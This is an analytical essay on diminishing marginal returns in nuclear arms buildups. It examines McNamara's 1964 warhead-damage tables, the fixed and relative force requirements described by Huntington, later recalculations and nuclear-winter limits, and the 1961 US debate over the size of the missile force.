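# Diminishing Military Returns and "Sufficiency" as a Brake on Peacetime Arms Buildups

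## What saturation and sufficiency mean in an arms competition

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in *Arms Races* (1958) as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime. Races have ended in war, in agreements, and in one side giving up. A race could also end because each new weapon adds less than the one before, until more are not worth buying. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made the best-known argument of this kind when he estimated that a few hundred warheads would be enough to ruin the Soviet Union.

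The marginal return on a weapon is the extra military effect of buying one more. Suppose a country wants to be able to wreck a rival's industry with bombs that cost $100 million each, and each bomb can destroy the industry of one city or town. The largest city holds 30% of the industry, the next three hold 20%, 10% and 5%, and 35 small towns hold 1% each. A sensible planner targets the largest places first.

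| Bomb | Industry it destroys | Running total | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 30% | $3.3 million |
| 2nd | 20% | 50% | $5 million |
| 3rd | 10% | 60% | $10 million |
| 4th | 5% | 65% | $20 million |
| 5th | 1% | 66% | $100 million |
| 6th | 1% | 67% | $100 million |

Saturation is the point past which marginal returns fall close to zero. Here it comes after the fourth bomb, even though over a third of the industry is still standing. What counts as close to zero is a matter of judgment, since a rich and frightened government might think another 1% is worth $100 million.

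The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated that spending $800 million on fallout shelters in new buildings would save an additional 3 to 4% of the American population in a nuclear war. A further $1 billion, for shelters with no other use, would save less than 1% more. Each percentage point would therefore cost $200 million to $270 million under the first programme and over $1 billion under the second. McNamara rejected the second programme and asked for a $10 million trial of the first, which Congress had already refused once.

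Sufficiency is a policy of stopping at a force the government judges large enough for its purpose, whatever the rival builds. A government has good reason to adopt this policy when a larger force would add little military value, but a poor country, or one with modest aims, may stop even when a larger force would still add a lot.

### Fixed and relative requirements

Whether a government can safely ignore what its rival builds depends on what its own weapons are for. A fixed requirement is a military goal whose size does not depend on the rival's forces, such as being able to destroy 200 cities. A relative requirement is a goal defined by comparison with the rival's forces, such as having the larger fleet.

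Suppose a country wants to be able to destroy 200 of its rival's cities and has enough missiles to do it. The rival then buys 300 more missiles and aims them at the first country's cities. The people in those cities are in more danger, but the first country's existing missiles can still destroy the same 200 cities, so it does not need to buy more in response.

Suppose instead that a country wants a fleet 1.5 times the size of its rival's. If the rival has 20 battleships, the country needs 30. If the rival then builds 10 more, the country must build 15 more to restore the ratio. It needs its forty-fifth battleship as much as it needed its thirtieth, and either side can start another round.

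Returns can also flatten under a relative requirement, but they do so as the ratio of forces rises. Huntington thought that raising a superiority of 2:1 to 3:1 was rarely worth the money and the tension. A navy content with 2:1 must still build two ships for each one its rival builds, however large the fleets are.

Huntington, who called fixed goals "absolute", found both sorts of goal in the British navy. Britain set the number of its capital ships (the big-gun vessels that fought other fleets) by comparison with foreign navies, and the number of its cruisers by the needs of its empire. He concluded that arms races would be impossible if every state had fixed goals. Even one state that held consistently to a fixed goal would prevent a full-scale race, because its rival, whatever ratio it wanted, would be building toward a number that did not change.

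He doubted that this happened often. He thought a fixed goal was feasible only for a state outside the balance of power or at its edge, and that any other government announcing one was more likely to be hiding, from its rivals or from itself, that it cared about relative strength. His example was Germany, whose leaders believed that the Army Law of 1893 had given them a force no other power could surpass. They turned from the army to building a navy. In 1911 they discovered that they were inferior on land to France and Russia and had to expand the army quickly.

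The German army's job was to beat other armies, though, so it is hard to see how its goal could have been fixed. A much better example from Huntington's list of fixed goals is the American air policy of 1956, which aimed at a "sufficiency of airpower" to devastate the Soviet Union in an all-out war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later argued that nuclear weapons had made relative strength unimportant. His claim depends on no state being able to launch a disarming attack with confidence. If that condition holds, he wrote in a passage that The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes, "force comparisons are irrelevant".

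### The nuclear vocabulary

Deterrence by threat of retaliation means that a government refrains from attacking because it expects ruin in return. Assured destruction, the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing its surprise attack, makes the threat credible. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) called this ability the essence of deterrence.

A first strike can simply mean using nuclear weapons first. McNamara pointed out that when strategists speak of a first-strike capability, they normally mean the capacity to eliminate the victim's ability to hit back. A second-strike capability consists of nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate.

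A country can own many bombs and still have no second-strike capability if the bombs sit on a few airfields within easy reach of the enemy. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the assumption that deterrence follows automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. He thought deterrence would take sustained effort and hard choices, and that its conditions were especially demanding for forces based close to the enemy. So a country has to work to meet Waltz's condition of a second-strike capability, and the number of warheads it has in storage is a poor guide to whether it has succeeded.

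Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, instead of its cities. McNamara favoured it for a time. In a 1962 speech, reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, he described the aim in a nuclear war as "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". Damage limitation is the wider goal of reducing the harm an enemy can do, by destroying its weapons before launch, intercepting them or sheltering people.

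In theory, assured destruction sets a fixed requirement, while the requirements for counterforce and damage limitation grow with the rival's arsenal, since every missile the rival adds is another to destroy or intercept. An American missile that is surplus for assured destruction might therefore still be badly needed for counterforce or damage limitation.

Damage limitation also has diminishing returns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of McNamara's statements, records his view that successive additions to each defensive system had diminishing value. This held for any given level of Soviet offensive strength, but the Soviets could change that level.

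### Why a rivalry might stop short of exhaustion

If each side wants to be ahead, neither has a military reason to stop at any particular size. The limit has to come from something else, usually the budget. Huntington observed that a quantitative race, in which states build more weapons of existing types rather than develop new ones, takes a growing share of the national product.

Argentina and Chile began such a race in 1892 over a boundary dispute. They agreed in 1899 to restrain spending but resumed the race two years later. In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American minister that the burden was beyond his country's capacity, and that Chile must now either use its armaments or reduce them. The two countries settled in 1902, agreeing to limit their navies and submit the boundary to arbitration.

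Saturation could stop an arms buildup well before it absorbed a whole economy. Two governments could go on hating each other, with plenty of money left, and still find nothing worth adding to their arsenals. But reluctant taxpayers or a belief that war is unlikely could also keep a long peacetime competition limited. We can't tell which of these is at work just from the fact that a country spends a modest share of its income on weapons.

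A technical ceiling on useful weapons does not stop anyone from buying useless ones. According to the Joint Chiefs' digest, McNamara said in 1966 that a nation can reach a point where more hardware adds nothing to its security, and that the United States had reached it. The same year he said that the American missile force was several times the size that assured destruction required, and that he proposed to keep it that way.

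Planners had reason to want a margin, because they feared a worse attack than they expected and the missiles had other possible targets. Appearances also mattered. In its introduction to documents on the period, the National Security Archive (2021) observes that neither superpower wanted to be in an "inferior" position and that both sought strategic advantage. Inferiority is relative, and a government may pay to avoid it even where the extra missiles would make no difference in a war.

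The word "sufficiency" has its own history of this kind. President Richard Nixon's administration adopted "strategic sufficiency" as its official standard, and the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) spelled it out in four points:

1. High confidence that American second-strike forces could deter an all-out surprise attack.
2. No incentive for the Soviet Union to strike first in a crisis.
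3. The ability to prevent the Soviets from causing significantly more deaths and industrial damage than they themselves would suffer.
4. Defences able to keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

A government could meet the first of these with a fixed requirement, but the third depends on a comparison between the two countries. If the Soviets built shelters for their population, American planners would have to respond even though the United States was no easier to attack than before. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Nixon needed a formula that would placate hawks who wanted superiority while he negotiated with a Soviet government that would never concede it. The formula was close to what Huntington had suspected eleven years earlier, a relative goal with a name that made it sound fixed.

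### Four questions for each case

Whether returns have diminished depends on what is measured. As an arsenal grows, the amount of industry it can destroy may level off while the number of missiles it can destroy is still rising. In a battle, the natural measure is the chance of winning, which depends on what both sides put in (economists write this relation as a contest success function). Even with the measure settled, someone has to choose how much is enough. American officials in the 1960s set the standard, without deriving it from a calculation, at destroying 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who called this a "judgment" reached by the Secretary of Defense and accepted by the President and Congress.

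A rough way to tell whether a requirement is fixed or relative is to imagine that the rival doubles its forces overnight and see whether the goal itself grows. The 1969 criteria show why it is worth applying this test to each part of a policy separately, whatever the policy is called.

Even when the number of weapons that must reach their targets is fixed, a rival can raise the saturation point by improving its accuracy or building missile defences. Both reduce *s*, the fraction of a country's force that will survive an attack and get through. If 200 weapons must arrive, the country has to buy 200/*s* before any attack, which is 250 weapons at *s* = 0.8 and 2,000 at *s* = 0.1.

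McNamara's 1966 memorandum to Johnson shows how large the effect could be. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman II missiles, which sat in underground silos, and $14.2 million on Polaris missiles, which submarines carried. When McNamara counted only the payload that would work and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost rose to $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris. The Polaris figure was the same for a light attack. A country in this position can keep the size of the force it needs nearly constant by buying weapons that are hard to find, whereas buying more of the vulnerable kind would be ruinously expensive.

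In the speech that the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara predicted that a heavy American missile defence would lead the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. If a defence can cheaply raise the number of weapons needed to reach saturation, and offsetting that increase is expensive, a fixed requirement behaves much like a relative one.

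Sometimes there is direct evidence that officials rejected spending because of diminishing returns. In 1961 the armed services proposed strategic forces that would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than the $31.3 billion McNamara recommended. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara advised against the addition because of "strongly diminishing returns".

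Budget totals are harder to interpret. By the Joint Chiefs' figures, annual spending on strategic offensive and defensive forces fell from $9.8 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $6.5 billion in 1967, while the whole defence budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The strategic share fell from 22% to 11%. This decline could reflect a government that had noticed flattening returns. It could also have happened because the country had finished paying for most of its new missiles and was now fighting in Vietnam, and the digest suggests that the war may have been the overriding reason. The digest also describes the cuts in defensive forces as unwarranted, given the growing Soviet threat.

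## McNamara's calculation of how many warheads would destroy the Soviet Union

In December 1964, McNamara sent President Johnson a top-secret Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, with a table estimating the damage that different numbers of American warheads would do to Soviet cities. The table counts only warheads that reach their targets, so the United States had to buy a larger force.

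### Measuring a warhead by the area it destroys

Each warhead in the table has a yield of one megaton, which means that it releases as much energy as a million tons of TNT. This was about the average for an American intercontinental missile in the early 1960s. To compare bombs of other sizes, analysts convert yield into equivalent megatons, a measure of the area that a weapon can destroy by blast:

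equivalent megatons = (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. The area within that distance grows with the square of the distance, and so with the yield raised to the power 2/3. An eight-megaton bomb reaches twice as far as a one-megaton bomb and flattens four times the area, so it counts as four equivalent megatons.

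*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, compares a one-megaton weapon with a 100-kiloton weapon. The larger weapon has ten times the yield but destroys only about 4.6 times the area, so ten separate 100-kiloton weapons would destroy more than twice as much area as the single large one. The formula behind these figures covers only blast, not fire or fallout.

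### What each added warhead destroys

The Pentagon assumed a Soviet population of 240 million in 1970, with 140 million in cities, and warheads aimed to kill as many people as possible. It did the calculation twice, first with the Soviet Union's existing fallout protection, which the Pentagon thought minimal, and then with a nationwide shelter programme.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Deaths with existing protection | Deaths with national shelters | Industry destroyed |
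|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (11%) | 17 million (7%) | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 32 million (13%) | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 51 million (21%) | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 74 million (31%) | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million (45%) | 87 million (36%) | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 95 million (39%) | 80% |

The marginal return is the increase in deaths from one row to the next, divided by the number of warheads added. With existing protection, the first hundred warheads kill 25 million people, or 250,000 each. The second hundred kill another 21 million, or 210,000 each, bringing the total to 46 million. The next 200 kill another 22 million, or only 110,000 each.

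| Warheads | Added deaths | Deaths per added warhead | Industry destroyed per 100 added warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 25 million | 250,000 | 50 percentage points |
| 100 to 200 | 21 million | 210,000 | 15 points |
| 200 to 400 | 22 million | 110,000 | 4.5 points |
| 400 to 800 | 26 million | 65,000 | 0.75 points |
| 800 to 1,200 | 15 million | 37,500 | 0.5 points |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 9 million | 22,500 | 0.25 points |

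Industrial damage increases little after 400 warheads. Quadrupling the attack to 1,600 raises the share of industry destroyed from 74% to 80%, but it raises the number of dead by about 74%, from 68 million to 118 million. McNamara told Johnson that going from 400 warheads to 800 would add only about ten percentage points to the share of the population killed, which amounts to 26 million more deaths.

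The usual claim that destruction levelled off after a few hundred warheads is true of factories, but the number of deaths kept rising. Each additional warhead would kill fewer people than the one before, though even the last four hundred would kill nine million.

A national fallout shelter programme would raise the number of warheads needed to kill a given number of people. With shelters, 400 warheads would kill 51 million people instead of 68 million. Linear interpolation between the table's rows suggests that the Americans would then need about 700 warheads to kill 68 million. The figures for industrial damage stay the same because fallout shelters don't protect factories.

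### Why the curve bends

Additional warheads would destroy less and less because they would fall on smaller and smaller Soviet cities. The ten largest cities held about 8% of the population and 25% of industrial capacity, and the hundred largest held 24% and 64%. The next hundred added only 6% of the population and 9% of industrial capacity. McNamara noted that after about 850 warheads, each additional one would hit a town of fewer than 20,000 people.

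Industry was much more concentrated than people, so industrial damage levels off at fewer warheads than deaths do. Fallout probably widens the gap. Between 800 and 1,200 warheads, each additional warhead adds 37,500 deaths, which is more people than lived in the towns under attack at that stage. Some of the victims must have lived elsewhere, and fallout drifting downwind could have killed them without damaging any machinery.

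The curve depends on a country's cities. The Department of Defense also estimated what Soviet ten-megaton warheads would do to the United States. A hundred would kill 88 million Americans, 42% of the population, and destroy 39% of industry. Each doubling would then destroy about ten more percentage points of industry, reaching 50% at 200 warheads, 61% at 400 and 71% at 800. In the Soviet Union, going from 400 one-megaton warheads to 800 added only three percentage points. If Soviet planners wanted to destroy American industry, they therefore still had a reason to add warheads when American planners had almost no reason to do so.

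People can also leave the cities. With the population spread out, the early warheads would kill far fewer people, so the curve would bend less. McKinzie and colleagues describe a 1979 report in which Science Applications, a Pentagon contractor, studied how to kill Soviet citizens after an evacuation. American intelligence believed that the Soviets planned to move people beyond a belt eight nautical miles wide around each major city. The contractor warned that an attacker would have to find the evacuees before killing them, and might have to take weapons away from industrial targets.

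*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared government studies of a large American attack. Even for a population that stayed at home, the studies' estimates of Soviet deaths ranged from 50 million to 100 million. McNamara's table doesn't show this uncertainty because it gives a single figure in each cell.

### Later versions of the table

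The Pentagon revised the figures within a year. The 1964 table measured industry with an index that combined gross industrial product with war-supporting industries. Because these industries were clustered in a few places, a small attack seemed to destroy a large share of the total. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) switched to gross industrial product alone, which lowered the estimated industrial damage at every level of attack. Its estimates of deaths from the smaller attacks were somewhat higher.

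In his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence, McNamara said that 400 delivered weapons would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. In 1964 he had put the losses from the same number of weapons at 28% of the population and 74% of industry.

In their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, the former Pentagon analysts Enthoven and Smith published another version of the calculation. The State Department notes that McNamara had used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress. The figures are again for one-megaton equivalents, but the first hundred do more damage than in the 1964 version.

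| Warheads delivered | Population killed, 1964 | Population killed, Enthoven and Smith | Industry destroyed, 1964 | Industry destroyed, Enthoven and Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% (25 million) | 15% (37 million) | 50% | 59% |
| 200 | 19% (46 million) | 21% | 65% | 72% |

Returns diminish faster in these figures. The second hundred warheads raise the share of the population killed by 6 percentage points and the share of industry destroyed by 13, compared with 8 and 15 in the 1964 table. Analysts could change any single entry substantially by altering what they counted as industry or how they modelled deaths, but in every version returns fall steeply within the first few hundred warheads because the Soviet Union had a limited number of large cities.

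### Where the standard of damage came from

Officials had to choose a standard of damage before they could use the table to set a number of warheads. In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing 25% of the population and destroying more than two-thirds of industrial capacity would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. McKinzie and colleagues date this passage to his November 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), the early standard was 25 to 30% of the population and two-thirds of industry, and McNamara later lowered it to 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry.

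On the 1964 figures, again assuming a straight line between rows, about 330 warheads would kill a quarter of the population and about 240 would destroy two-thirds of industry. Meeting the standard would therefore take a little under the 400 warheads at which McNamara saw returns begin to diminish rapidly, so it is reasonable to suspect that someone chose the standard by looking at the curve.

McNamara never claimed to have used evidence about Soviet leaders to determine how much destruction would deter them. In 1964 he wrote that the question of how much was needed "cannot be answered precisely". The next year he told President Johnson that "we cannot and need not state with precision" what the amount was, but that the country had to be able to inflict it whatever the cost.

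The numbers appear to be based on the distribution of people and industry among Soviet cities. The 100 largest cities held 24% of the population and 64% of industry, and the 150 largest held 27% and 69%. When McNamara compared the costs of different missiles and bombers in the same memorandum, he used a target list of about 150 cities, which he said held a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industrial capacity. He also wrote that damage on this scale would be intolerable to "any industrialized nation". But in the United States, the ten largest cities alone held a quarter of the population, while nearly a hundred were needed to account for two-thirds of industry. Pairing a quarter of the population with two-thirds of industry therefore fits the Soviet Union but would be an odd standard for industrialized nations in general.

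The 1965 revision also suggests that the number of warheads was chosen before the percentages. The new index lowered the share of industry that 400 warheads could destroy, and McNamara later lowered his industrial standard from two-thirds to half. This may have been a reasonable adjustment, since the same damage now counted as a smaller share of industry. Even so, the Department of Defense continued to base its cost estimates for assured destruction on the ability to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads.

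The population half of the standard is harder to explain this way, because the deaths column has no sharp bend. And if the passage really dates from 1962, it is older than the 1964 table, though the Pentagon could have had earlier calculations. The most likely explanation is that officials picked a level of damage that seemed horrifying and that a few hundred warheads could achieve. That may have been a good choice, but if they chose it for those reasons, the standard is not independent evidence that a few hundred warheads would deter.

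### Does physical damage measure deterrence?

Keith Payne, president of the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, objects to the whole method in *How Much is Enough?* (2010). He argues that planners can calculate how many targets a force will destroy but have no formula for turning that into a deterrent effect. Whether a threat works depends on the opponent's values, stakes and ways of making decisions, and on whether the opponent believes it.

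A leader may care less about factories than about deeply buried bunkers, which some governments put great effort into building. Leaders with apocalyptic beliefs may accept the loss of everything. Payne also thinks that in a regional crisis, where American survival is not at stake, an opponent may not believe a threat to kill a huge number of civilians. A smaller and more accurate weapon could then deter better than a larger one. He concludes that no number of nuclear weapons has a predictable deterrent effect.

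Payne quotes the opposing view that no sane adversary would accept a serious risk of losing its society for any political or military gain. On this view, ten to a hundred warheads able to survive an attack would be more than enough. He replies that such confidence may have been reasonable in the Cold War, when there was one familiar opponent, but is much less reasonable with many unfamiliar ones.

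He is right that the table cannot show that 400 warheads deter, but the argument for stopping there does not depend on it. If losing 74% of its industry would not stop a government from attacking, it is hard to believe that losing 77% would. Uncertainty about what deters is therefore a poor reason to buy another 400 warheads for use against cities. The number that deters could also be far below 400, not just above it.

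His objection is stronger where the opponent values something other than its cities. If the Soviet leadership feared most for its missiles and command posts, a table of cities cannot show where the returns on threatening those targets would level off.

### The 2001 recalculation

McKinzie and colleagues revisited the problem using population data from 1999 and a personal computer. They asked how many 475-kiloton weapons a country would need to threaten a quarter of another country's population. The largest warhead on American Trident submarine missiles has that yield.

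Their data divided each country into small cells. For each cell, they added up the population within nine kilometres, then chose the most crowded circles that did not overlap. They assigned one warhead to each circle and counted everyone inside as threatened, continuing until the circles held 25% of the population.

| Country | Quarter of the population | 475-kiloton weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
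| Russia | 38 million | 51 |
| United States | 65 million | 124 |
| China | 320 million | 368 |
| United Kingdom | 14 million | 19 |
| France | 14 million | 25 |

A 475-kiloton weapon counts as about 0.6 equivalent megatons, so the 51 weapons for Russia total about 31 equivalent megatons. The 1964 table implied about 330 equivalent megatons for a quarter of the Soviet population. Part of the difference is that Russia has far fewer people than the Soviet Union had, and much of the rest comes from the nine-kilometre radius.

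The nine-kilometre radius comes from a model by the physicist Theodore Postol, in which a nuclear explosion over a city starts a mass fire, with a whole district burning at once. By the study's figures, the blast from a 475-kiloton air burst severely damages wooden houses only out to about 5.4 kilometres and ordinary concrete-framed buildings only out to about 2.1. A circle with a nine-kilometre radius covers nearly three times the area of severe blast damage to wooden houses and almost eighteen times the area for concrete-framed buildings.

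McKinzie and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by simulating an attack on European Russia with all 192 warheads from one Trident submarine. If everyone was in a reinforced-concrete building and only damage to the buildings killed them, 17.6 million people died. A more general blast model gave 34.9 million deaths, and the mass-fire model gave 54.3 million. The choice of model therefore tripled the death toll, a slightly larger increase than McNamara's table shows for going from 100 warheads to 400.

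If Postol's model is right, deaths rise faster with the number of warheads than McNamara's planners thought, and a much smaller force could meet the same standard. But McKinzie and colleagues took the 25% threshold from McNamara, so their result shows how few weapons could meet his standard, and Payne could object to it just as he does to McNamara's.

China's figure is high because a quarter of its population is 320 million people. The most crowded circles hold far fewer people than that, so the attacker must also target less crowded ones. A government that wants to deter China can either build seven times as many weapons as it would need for Russia or decide that threatening a smaller share of China's larger population is enough.

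### When more warheads harm the attacker

Smoke from burning cities could also limit the number of useful weapons, an effect that McNamara's table leaves out. The smoke may rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, and block sunlight for years. The resulting cold, known as nuclear winter, would damage harvests everywhere, including in the country that launched the attack. The marginal return on a warhead could then be negative, if its smoke did more harm at home than the attacker gained by destroying one more city.

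Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, tried to find the point at which this happens. They assumed the best case for the attacker, in which every weapon hits its target, there are no accidents, and nobody retaliates. The only harm to the attacker comes from the change in climate.

They used estimates in which a hundred nuclear explosions could produce about seven million tonnes of soot. The soot would reduce sunlight by 20% and global precipitation by 19%, and temperatures would fall lower than at any time in the past thousand years. They expected world food production to fall by 10 to 20%. In 2007 and 2008, a shortfall of less than 1% led many countries to ban food exports, so a loss of 10% or more might stop most of the food trade. Many countries would then have to feed themselves, possibly without imported fuel and fertilizer.

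They then examined the United States, a rich country with enough farmland to feed its population without trade, and concluded that even it would suffer unacceptable damage at home if it used more than 100 weapons. They also estimated that 100 weapons would kill about 34 million people in China and judged this enough to deter. That is about 2.5% of the Chinese population, a tenth of the share that McNamara required. Their limit of 100 therefore depends on a judgment about deterrence, as McNamara's calculation did.

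The inputs are also very uncertain. In their model, each degree of cooling could reduce the harvest by anywhere from about 5% to 50%. Firestorms, which send the most soot into the stratosphere, could make up about 10% to 60% of the large fires. They also assumed that soot grows only with the square root of the number of weapons. Under that assumption, cutting an attack from 7,000 weapons to 100 would reduce the soot only about eightfold, so much of the harm to the attacker would come from the first hundred.

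Even if the limit is correct, it applies to weapons used. Pearce and Denkenberger argue that there is little benefit in owning more weapons than a country could safely use, but a government that fears a surprise attack may want 500 in the hope that 100 survive. The harm a country would suffer from using its own weapons is also a stronger reason not to strike first than not to retaliate, because a country that has just lost its cities has much less to protect.

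Scientists still disagree about whether the smoke would rise high enough. According to a commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the two main camps are at Rutgers University and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Rutgers researchers expect firestorms to carry large amounts of soot upward. The Los Alamos researchers find that firestorms would be very unlikely to form, even where there is a lot to burn, so hardly any soot would reach the stratosphere. Moisture is one reason for the disagreement. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses in a rising plume, which pushes the smoke higher, so a simulation of dry air can underestimate the danger.

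Studies also disagree about how much a given amount of soot would cool the planet. *Nuclear winter* compares a 1984 study, whose model divided the atmosphere into six layers, with a 2019 study that used 66. The first found cooling of 15 to 20 degrees Celsius after a very large release of soot, and the second found about 8 degrees. No nuclear winter has occurred, so researchers cannot check either figure directly.

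According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a recent US National Academies report on the subject aimed mainly to identify research gaps and help scientists coordinate future studies. The committee split the problem into steps, starting with how much soot the explosions and resulting fires would send into the upper atmosphere.

The newest simulations support those who expect serious climate effects. In the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026), Ananth Ranjithkumar and Jim Haywood report that even a small regional nuclear war could disrupt the global climate for years and spread fallout far beyond the war zone. If they are right, extra warheads would begin to harm the attacker well before it reached McNamara's 400. The climate effects would be small if the Los Alamos researchers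 are right about firestorms, and the attacker would then face only the diminishing returns shown in the 1964 table.

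## Whether the calculation set the size of the American missile force, 1956–1967

Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, argued before McNamara did that a limited nuclear force would be enough. In 1956 he called for a "sufficiency of airpower", which Huntington later included in his examples of fixed goals. Quarles reasoned that once each side could devastate the other and neither could prevent it, having more aircraft than the enemy would not protect anyone.

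Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, thought that about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each would be enough. The Navy called this finite deterrence because it wanted to threaten a finite list of industrial cities and command centres. Burke would have kept some bombers and land-based missiles, but he thought an enemy could find and destroy them, so a president would feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, while submarine missiles could be held back. William Burr (2009) published the Navy's papers on the subject in *The U.S. Navy and "Finite Deterrence"* for the National Security Archive.

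A 1957 Navy report already contained a rough damage curve. It estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred, so each of the first ten would cause three times as many as each of the next ninety. In early 1960, President Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, learned that Polaris could hit 232 targets, enough to destroy all of Russia. He asked why the country then needed other missiles, bombers and overseas bases. He reported being told that this was "someone else's problem".

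Researchers at RAND, which did much of its work for the Air Force, thought this made deterrence look too easy. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) assumed that advocates of minimum deterrence had in mind something like ten million Soviet dead. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and had recovered. Its leaders would not take such a loss lightly, but in a crisis they might expect the United States to strike first and kill as many as 150 million. Attacking first and losing ten million to American retaliation could then look like the smaller risk. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted the United States to be able to threaten many times that number.

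They also objected that the usual "overkill" calculations counted the weapons that existed before a Soviet attack, though only those that survived it could be used to retaliate. Because a war might start by miscalculation, they thought the country needed forces that could limit the damage if deterrence failed. They concluded that these requirements ruled out the savings the Navy's supporters hoped for and would "dictate some expansion".

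Most of this critique is compatible with a flattening curve, since Wohlstetter and Rowen would probably have been satisfied by the 68 million deaths that McNamara later expected from 400 warheads. The exception is their demand for damage limitation, which remains even once the threat to Soviet cities is secure.

Burke lost the argument in Washington. According to Burr, the Air Force wanted a large missile force for counterforce, Eisenhower was too unsure of Soviet strength to choose Polaris alone, and Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, were accusing the Republicans of letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles. When McNamara took office in January 1961, he heard briefings on both approaches, and RAND's case for counterforce impressed him more.

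### The comparison of September 1961

By September 1961 McNamara was advising Kennedy to reject two extremes. A force that could only destroy cities would be of little use if war came anyway, and would do less to deter attacks on America's allies. A force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike was almost certainly out of reach, because the Soviets could defeat the attempt cheaply with submarines and protected missiles. Trying to build one might also provoke an arms race.

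McNamara recommended a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 100 of them mobile, and 656 Polaris missiles for mid-1967. The Air Force and Navy together proposed 2,600 Minuteman and 720 Polaris missiles. Their proposals, which also included more bombers and tankers, would have cost $9.7 billion more than his over five years.

McNamara compared the two forces by estimating what share of each kind of Soviet target they would destroy after absorbing a well-planned surprise attack. He made the estimates under optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions. Censors removed some of the pessimistic assumptions from the published text, but they appear in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961). In the pessimistic case, the Soviets would destroy 70% of the Minuteman missiles in fixed sites before launch, and only 1.25% of the bombers would get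 close enough to drop their bombs.

| Soviet targets, 1967 | McNamara's force, pessimistic | Services' force, pessimistic | McNamara's force, median | Services' force, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in cities | 68% | 68% | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 81% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Unprotected long-range missile sites | 43% | 97% | 82% | 97% |
| Unprotected shorter-range missile sites | 2% | 96% | 85% | 92% |
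| Hardened missile silos | 1% | 5% | 7% | 25% |

With the extra $9.7 billion, the services' force would have destroyed no more urban industry, but in the pessimistic case it would have more than doubled the expected destruction of unprotected long-range missile sites. McNamara assumed up to 200 of these sites, with two missiles each, so the services' force would have destroyed about 108 more. His verdict of "strongly diminishing returns" held for cities but not for those missile sites, at least in the pessimistic case.

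The services' force did so much better because far more of it would survive. It had 41% more weapons on alert than McNamara's, but in the pessimistic case it would deliver three times as many, 1,912 against 638. This is probably because a Soviet attack of a given size can destroy only a limited number of silos. Losing about 630 Minuteman missiles would leave about 270 of a force of 900 in fixed sites, but about 1,670 of a force of 2,300.

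The gains also depended on the Soviets leaving their missiles in the open. McNamara had no evidence that they were building hardened silos, but he thought it such a logical step that he allowed for as many as 1,100. Under pessimistic assumptions, his force would destroy about 11 of those and the services' force about 55. So if the Soviets built the silos, most of what the extra money bought against missiles would be lost.

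The figures for cities are suspicious because the two forces destroyed exactly the same share of urban industry in both years McNamara examined, 1965 and 1967, and under all three sets of assumptions. Major W. Y. Smith, an aide to Kennedy's military adviser General Maxwell Taylor, suggested in his *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor* (1961) that this was because the planners had held the Polaris submarines back from the first retaliatory strikes. If they set aside much the same weapons for cities in each case, the result would be the same however many other missiles the country owned, and the comparison would not show what extra missiles could have done to cities. The table of warheads and damage that McNamara sent to Johnson in 1964 is much better evidence that returns against cities were flat.

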